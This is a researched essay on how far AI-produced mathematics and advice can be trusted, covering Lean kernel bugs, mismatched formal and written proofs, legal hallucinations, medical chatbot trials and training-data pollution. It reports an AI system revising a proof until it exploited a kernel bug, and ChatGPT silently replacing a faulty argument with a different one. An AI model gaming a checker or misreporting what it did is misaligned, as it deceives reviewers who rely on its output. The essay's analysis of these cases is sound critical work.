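The regress objection is that a proof checker is also software, so somebody has to check it too. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. A mistake in the kernel could have far-reaching effects if it let through a contradiction, because any statement follows from a contradiction. DeMillo and Lipton warn that one false result in a core library would likewise let people "prove" anything.

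In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. The fault was in the program, not in the logic it implements. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, who leads its developers, explains that they had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

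An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that nanoda shared with the official kernel, but de Moura's more detailed account contradicts this. Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel left out. It accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed, so only an out-of-date version accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the official kernel's bug, because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. When one checker is modelled on another, the two can therefore have correlated errors, as AI reviewers can.

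Even kernels with unrelated bugs give limited protection against an AI system that keeps revising a proof until it passes, because the system may find a version that exploits a bug in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In October, Lean's developers released a version with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under close human supervision. A compiler bug could still make con-leche accept a bad proof, so the developers also made a Rust version, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

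This doesn't end the regress, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and that proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. But most mathematicians already accept such an assumption when they read an ordinary proof, so relying on con-leche requires little additional trust.

Defenders of formal proof can also point out that all mathematical checking relies on something fallible. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a program that checked almost two thousand configurations, and readers had to trust that program, which was written for that one proof. Clason and colleagues argue that a system like Lean lets readers trust one shared checker, which its users have examined for years, instead of each separate argument. If someone finds a bug in the checker, anyone can run the old proofs through the corrected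 version, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Journals have no comparable way to recheck old papers when they discover that referees have been missing a certain kind of error.

The defenders have the better argument on this point. The summer's bugs show that a single "verified" label on AI-written code is not enough, but also that people can find and repair faults in the checker quickly. A reader should still ask which kernels and versions accepted a proof and which axioms it uses.

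### Does a Lean proof certify the written proof?

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper in ordinary mathematical language, with a set of Lean files that it described as formalising the results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean had not checked the argument in the paper.

They first demonstrate the problem with a school-level theorem. Let

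*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

ChatGPT was given a faulty proof that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is never negative on the stated range because a square can't be negative and *x* + 1 is at least 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof is therefore valid and the theorem is true, but the argument ChatGPT was given is still wrong.

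Because of how AI systems produce formal proofs, they are likely to substitute different arguments for those in the written proof. The system starts with a formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean version, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the statement, not whether it follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

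The Navier–Stokes mismatch is in an estimate called Lemma 8.6. It involves an operation *N* that differentiates a function in one direction, and its inverse *N*<sup>−1</sup>, which undoes this. Write ‖*F*‖<sub>*r*</sub> for the largest size reached by a function *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The paper states that

‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>,

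so controlling *m* derivatives of the output takes four more derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean files needs five more:

‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>.

Here *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> are constants that don't depend on *F*. The second estimate is weaker, because it requires control over an additional derivative.

The difference comes from the sums used in the two proofs. Both split *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. Undoing *N* can multiply that by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>, which leaves |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>. *F* is a function of two variables, so the number of waves near a given frequency grows only in proportion to |*k*|, and the paper's sum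 is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with |*k*|<sup>−4</sup>, which is also finite but requires one more derivative. Nothing in this calculation suggests that the paper's estimate is false, but Lean did not check that estimate.

Bastounis and colleagues describe a second mismatch between the written and formal proofs, in a bound on the effect of pressure. The formal version depends on an additional quantity and derives its bound differently. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

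The blow-up theorem is therefore proved, and someone who only wants to know whether it is true can rely on the Lean files. But mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a technique from a paper without needing its main theorem. Anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another paper can't rely on the files for it, and has to check it by hand or settle for the five-derivative version.

Clason and colleagues found the same problem in much older mathematics. The written proofs they gave their agents used the restrictive textbook theorem to show that certain methods converge, but those methods don't satisfy its assumptions. The agents produced valid formal proofs without using that theorem. The conclusions were true, but because the formal proofs worked, nobody noticed the gaps in the written ones.

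One remedy could be to write the paper from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that translation instead. This still seems better, since the writer would start from an argument known to be valid. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. That rules out a method that works for all texts, but it doesn't show that a careful reader would fail on a particular paper.

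### Does anyone understand the proof?

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function that had been open since the nineteenth century. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. After running the code through Lean's checker, the organisation that develops Lean reported "full confidence" the next day that the proof was correct.

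No human can check the proof by reading it. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it, and would still have to work out how the parts fit together. Before Lean, such a proof would have been of little use, because nobody could have known whether it was correct. The hypothesis is now settled, and people can use it even though they can't follow the proof.

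DeMillo and Lipton's utility objection is that a proof nobody can read gives mathematicians only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", even if the statement is right, the kernel is perfect and the proof has no errors. Mathematicians value a proof because they can apply its methods elsewhere. On DeMillo and Lipton's account, a graduate student who learns no new way of thinking from a manuscript gets effectively nothing from it. They add that mathematicians have often given their highest honours to a second, more illuminating proof of a known theorem.

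DeMillo and Lipton are right about what an unreadable proof lacks, but knowing only that a theorem is true can still be very useful. Many papers assume an unproved conjecture, and their results hold without that assumption once someone proves the conjecture. Leech and colleagues expect the new theorem about the zeta function to have this effect on many other results. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians don't systematically go back and remove the word "if", and that work based on a conjecture is interesting whether or not the conjecture is true. The methods in such a paper may be interesting either way, but someone who needs its conclusion has good reason to care whether the conjecture is true.

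The mathematician Terence Tao is concerned that proofs may arrive faster than people can absorb them. In a July lecture recounted in Gary Marcus's *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Tao called this "proof indigestion" and distinguished solving open problems from building theory. DeMillo and Lipton describe Tao's later argument that mathematics has put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. Tao also warned that machine solutions people haven't absorbed "contaminate" an area, because people have less incentive to look for a more instructive route once a problem counts as solved. On this view, a correct proof can leave mathematicians worse off, at least for a while, than if the problem had stayed open.

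Tao would reform how mathematicians work, whereas DeMillo and Lipton deny that an unreadable machine-made argument is a proof. They disagree partly about the meaning of the word "proof", since both sides would accept that Lean can establish that a statement is true and that mathematicians also want to know why it is true.

Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, tries to specify what a paper should convey besides a proof. Authors choose a problem and an angle on it, set out a chain of reasoning, and support each link with detailed arguments. In Lehalle's view, a machine-checked script can replace only the detailed arguments. Lehalle thinks authors should still explain which links are weak, meaning that a better argument would strengthen the result, and which are strong enough for others to reuse. A list of Lean steps doesn't separate the main ideas from routine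 detail, although Lehalle allows that future software may help people extract those ideas.

If that works, AI systems may eventually explain their proofs as well as produce them. People would have to judge whether the explanations were faithful and useful, which Lean cannot test. A computer can now check whether a proof is valid in minutes or hours, but a mathematician may still need months to understand it.

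### What mathematicians asked of AI companies

Mathematicians had begun to respond before the October release. More than 8,000 signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI for rushing out the Navier–Stokes result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work, Infobae reports. On 29 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, published recommendations for AI companies. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI had formed the panel. The panel asked companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning results into marketing. It also asked them to formalise proofs where possible and ensure that mathematicians could understand and verify results before building on them, according to Mediafax.

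OpenAI followed only part of this advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that the company gave the average computing time but no figures for individual problems. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit notes that the panel had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The panel said its involvement did not mean it endorsed the results, and called publication "a first step" towards human understanding.

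Checking a proof first can conflict with publishing it promptly. OpenAI chose to check first with its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well defined. It had a written proof on 9 September but waited until the Lean version was complete on 16 October, according to a company statement that Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. It then announced the result, while a committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month because they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The advisory group called for its immediate release, and Woit complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that nobody outside could challenge the company's claims in the meantime. The committee's assessment of the main result consisted mostly of checking that the Lean statements agreed with the written claims.

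OpenAI could have avoided much of both problems by clearly stating on each manuscript, at release, whether a formal proof existed, who had compared its statement with the original problem, and whether anyone had checked the written argument. Readers could then have challenged a result immediately without mistaking it for one that experts had accepted.

DeMillo and Lipton would have the companies do more of the work. They suggest that a company choose one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. This would test whether the speaker understands the proof, which Lean can't do. Extending this to all 372 groups of results would be possible for audiences, since at an hour each the talks would take a little over nine working weeks, spread over many meetings. The company would probably find it much harder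 to send 372 speakers who understood the proofs well enough to answer questions.

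## Advice that reaches its user without expert review

Anyone who doubts a published proof can study it for months and tell other mathematicians what is wrong with it. Advice rarely gets that kind of attention, because it is usually private and concerns one person's situation, and that person may act on it within the hour. When someone with a sudden headache asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance, no expert reviews the answer. If it is wrong, perhaps nobody will ever learn that it came from a chatbot.

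The user has to decide whether to trust the adviser. Hardwig argued that people can rationally rely on experts if they have good reasons to think the experts have looked into the matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks where a novice could get such reasons. Goldman's novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject firm enough to judge which one is right. The novice can still draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and most of this evidence is weaker when the adviser is an AI system.

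### What a novice can go on

Many statements in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A chatbot can reply this way to almost any objection, whether or not it is right, so users learn little from how well it argues. They can still check the few things that require no expertise, such as whether a court case the chatbot cites exists.

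They can also ask a second chatbot. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two advisers' endorsements of a claim *H*. The strength of their combined evidence for *H* is

*P*(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / *P*(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

In an invented example, each adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the claim starts with even odds of being true. One endorsement raises its probability to 80%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. But if the second adviser repeats 90% of the first one's endorsements whether they are true or false, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman calls such an adviser a "non-discriminating reflector" and compares it to a guru's follower. Two chatbots trained on much the same text probably fall between independence and pure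 repetition.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not always true. For instance, it could fail if followers chose their guru carefully, because their choice would then be evidence that the guru was reliable. Copies of one model haven't chosen whom to agree with, so Coady's objection is not a reason to count their votes separately.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners know. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But a doctor who passes has also spent years questioning patients under supervision, and the exam score doesn't measure that experience.

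To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users of a chatbot know that its developer wants them to come back, and may know that developers train models partly on people's approval, but they can't tell whether either fact shaped a particular answer. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field especially hard for outsiders to detect, and a bias in a widely used model would be similarly hard to detect.

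Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't judge today whether an eclipse will occur in 2130, but anyone outside on the day can check the prediction. Novices can also see whether a repaired air conditioner works. This kind of evidence carries over best to AI, because one model answers the same kind of question for huge numbers of people, and researchers could collect a longer record than any lawyer or doctor has. But few users report what happened after they took the advice, and developers keep replacing the models. Users also can't infer much from ten good recipes about whether the same chatbot is reliable on drug interactions.

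### Invented cases in court

AI advice is usually private, but when it ends up in a legal filing, a judge and an opposing lawyer read it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, along with some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database had 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 1,455 in the May version (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

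Charlotin doesn't think that is very many. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the drop, though the latest figures may still rise as people report older decisions. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstatements of law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, though newer models have since replaced both.

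The database misses cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. No one knows how many people filed sound papers with AI's help, so the count can't provide an error rate. Specialist tools are at best a partial solution. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering.

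Courts have become harsher toward lawyers who cite nonexistent cases. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In February 2026 another New York judge found that 14 of the 60 cases in a trademark brief didn't exist, and entered a default judgment against the client because of the lawyer's conduct. The lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without personally checking the citations.

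People with more training and more power have made the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently from an AI answer to a web search. In October an appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a clerk had used AI on an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted made-up legislation, errors the judge had called "clerical".

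### Reports that clients paid for

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report that contained an invented quote from a court judgment and references to nonexistent papers. A government that buys a report from a large consulting firm may reasonably assume that someone at the firm has checked it. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm (Newsday, 2025). Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. iAfrica mistakenly puts the refund at $290,000, which was roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars.

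*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. The EU's cybersecurity agency admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained invented sources. In May 2026, EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports that 16 of the EY report's 27 citations were to nonexistent sources.

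KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents a month later. GPTZero, which had also examined EY's report, found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source. GPTZero sells software that finds such errors, so it has an interest in publicising them. But The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service also told the Financial Times that what KPMG had written about their use of AI was untrue or misleading, so the problem was not limited to citations.

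A famous firm's name is a credential in Goldman's sense, but these cases show it doesn't guarantee that anyone opened the sources. Outsiders caught the errors because the documents were public. Much consulting advice goes only to clients who hired the firm because they lacked the time or expertise to do the work themselves, and outsiders can't count the errors in those private reports. In a survey by the Management Consultancies Association, 76% of firms said they used AI for research.

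### Patients and doctors

Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can test advice on cases where they already know the correct answer. Bean and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

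When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

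Much of the information was lost between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones. Users faced Goldman's problem within a single conversation, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

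A model's exam score was also a poor guide to how well its users did. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of exam questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants didn't predict the failures either.

The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether people would benefit. The 2024 models already recognised relevant conditions in nearly every scenario, so more medical knowledge could not have closed most of that gap, but a model that asked better questions and stated its conclusion more clearly might do so.

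Doctors don't always benefit from good advice either. In a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians, those who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that more recent models helped less experienced doctors diagnose these diseases but didn't help specialists, and that biased output removed much of the gain.

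The harm from bad advice can exceed the benefit from good advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment compared each reader's performance with right and wrong suggestions, rather than randomly assigning doctors to a real AI system, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But it shows that even experts with all the evidence in front of them can abandon a correct judgement because of a wrong suggestion they believe came from an AI.

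### Why people approve what they should check

Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*, and effort is part of the explanation. *Black Box Warning* cites aviation research by Skitka and others, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as checking gets harder. Having the system explain its reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

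The job can also make approval the sensible choice. Suppose an employee has to review 50 recommendations a day, of which one is wrong, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take twelve and a half hours. Approving them all unchecked would take a few minutes, and the employee would be right 98% of the time. A manager who looks only at speed and accuracy will see an excellent reviewer, even though the employee has only signed off on the recommendations and has not removed any errors.

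An approver is more likely to check a recommendation properly if they have enough time, which limits how many one person can handle. The approver also needs independent information. A radiologist who records a rating before seeing the machine's can compare the two, but the lawyer in the trademark case could check AI output only against more AI output.

Approvers also have to be able to refuse. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotes in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the new version without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge then found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented. The clerk had checked the draft properly but didn't control what happened next. Offices can also weaken the power to refuse less obviously, for example by requiring a written reason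 for every rejection but not for approvals.

Finally, approvers need to find out what they missed. An employer could plant known errors among the recommendations, as the *BMJ* did with its reviewers, and tell each approver how many they caught. An approver who feels conscientious might learn that they caught only three out of 20. Professional liability may make approvers more careful, but it doesn't create any of these conditions.

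### Compared with what?

All of this may hold AI advice to the wrong standard, because many users would never have seen a lawyer. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed Charlotin's database, as saying it is no wonder that people turn to free or cheap AI tools in a country where most can't afford representation, but a scandal that the tools have let so many of them down. People without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI, as US courts have recognised, but are also the least able to spot an invented case, partly because they lack access to commercial legal databases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They may also start from a misunderstanding of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that a model will probably accept the mistake and build on it.

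AI advice should be compared with what people would have done without it, and the result depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI adviser's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time. It tells a tenant to sue for a $500 deposit, and the tenant loses a $50 filing fee if the advice is wrong. It also tells a patient to stop taking a medicine with unpleasant side effects. Stopping is worth $500 to the patient if the advice is right and does $20,000 worth of harm if it is wrong. A web search might have led either person to do the same thing, but with a 20% chance of being wrong. The table gives the average result of each choice.

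| | Tenant | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Acting on a web search (20% wrong) | +$390 | −$3,600 |
| Acting on AI advice (10% wrong) | +$445 | −$1,550 |

If *G* is the gain from good advice and *L* the loss from bad advice, following the advice is better than doing nothing only when the error rate is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 91% for the tenant, so even a poor adviser would be useful, but 2.4% for the patient.

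The AI advice is worse for the patient than doing nothing but much better than the web search, so its overall effect depends on what its users would have done without it. The chatbot reduces total harm if more than 43% of such patients would otherwise have acted on a web search. Below that share it increases harm, because it leads people to act who would have left things alone. Better and easier advice could lower the share who would have acted on a search by attracting people who would never have bothered to search.

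The error rate in this calculation has to be the rate for real users, because tests of the model alone would have given a badly wrong estimate for the advice in the Oxford trial. The trial also compared chatbot users with a control group that used ordinary sources, as defenders of AI advice ask, and the chatbot users did no better. This is evidence against the 2024 models as a source of medical advice for people who can search the web. It is weaker evidence about a tenant facing a hearing alone, who may find nothing usable in a search.

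Even when advice is worth the risk for its user, its mistakes may burden other people. A litigant with a weak case and no money for a lawyer may lose little by filing a brief that cites two invented precedents, but the opposing side still has to look for them, and the court has to hold a hearing about them.

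## How an unchecked claim enters the record and returns through a model

If someone publishes a chatbot's mistake, it can mislead people who never used the chatbot. The argument's fifth premise is that some unchecked claims return to the sources that people and models learn from. According to Ma, unreliable papers can pollute the literature, citation records and AI training data.

A false claim on a web page, in a preprint or in an encyclopedia article can spread in several ways. Another writer can copy it. A developer can include the document in a *training corpus*, the collection of text a model learns from. A chatbot that searches the web can find the claim and repeat it in an answer. A researcher can cite the original document, or whatever source the chatbot named, in a new paper, which gives the claim a more respectable source.

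### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would pick it up. The condition supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

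Anyone who read the preprints should have noticed that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section admitted the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Nature's report, which Smithsonian magazine summarises. Some of these answers were to questions that already used the name. They are weaker evidence, because a chatbot that searches for a word nobody else uses will find only the pages that invented it. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms instead, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies.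 It suggested bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled those out and turned to screens and blue light.

The disease then appeared in a journal. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in the discussion described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition whose mechanism was being researched. The journal retracted the paper sixteen months later. The editor's stated reason was that it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*). The authors disagreed with the decision.

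The measurements of the 250 patients didn't depend on that sentence. Nobody has established whether the authors found the reference through a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now named it. That is plausible, but to show it, someone would have to compare chatbots' answers from before and after the paper came out.

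### Training and search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the project around Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The archive is large, but one of its engineers told Baack that it holds a very small part of the web (*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, 2024).

A new claim usually takes months to reappear through training. Common Crawl published 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, or about one every five or six weeks, but a developer who downloads a snapshot still has to filter it, train a model and test it before release. The claim is also hard to remove. Deleting the original page doesn't change old snapshots or the models that have already learned from them. A developer can train a model further to correct a particular error, but only after somebody has noticed it.

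A claim can return much faster through search than through training. The chatbot queries a search index, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them, so it can repeat a claim within days of publication. If the page disappears or someone corrects it, later answers can change almost as quickly, unless other sites have copied the claim. The answers about bixonimania appeared within a few months of the first posts, which suggests search more than training, although the published accounts aren't conclusive.

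Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often chatbots cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited in the answers as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Many of those pages may be accurate. But Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a finding that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which could leave chatbots with a worse selection of sources than a person using a browser would have.

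Writers were recycling false claims long before chatbots. In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the made-up nickname, and Wikipedia's editors could then cite the newspapers. As with Goldman's guru and follower, the two sources agreed only because one had copied the other.

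| | Wikipedia loop | Search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the claim returns | However long it takes a writer to copy it | Days | Months |
| How to trace it | Dated history of every edit | Links in the answer | Tests of the model, and guesses about its data |
| How to remove it | Edit the article | Correct or delete the page | Correct or retrain the model |

Anyone can see from Wikipedia's edit history that the nickname was in the article before newspapers printed it. If a journalist copies a claim from a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else can check that the chatbot made it first. Once a model has been trained on a claim, even the developer may be unable to tell which page it came from.

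### A meaningless phrase

There is better evidence that "vegetative electron microscopy" entered models through training. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised papers from the 1950s read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 then used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

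Reviewers and editors at several journals let the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" through. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist using a pseudonym finally pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers and looked at how the models continued them. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the phrase. GPT-3 produced it consistently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

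This shows that the models had learned the phrase, but completing a passage from a badly scanned article is different from recommending the technique to a user. It also doesn't show where any of the 22 papers got the phrase. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't explain the papers from 2017 and 2019. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were using models to write, but fraudulent authors copying one another could have had the same effect. Most of the early examples included authors from Iran, and Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigated them, suspected a single network.

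Publishers were slow to correct the record. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended another, after the journal's editor-in-chief explained that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". It issued a correction only later. A developer could keep the phrase out of future models by removing every page that contains it from the training data, but that would also remove the articles explaining the mistake.

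### Papers that journals have withdrawn

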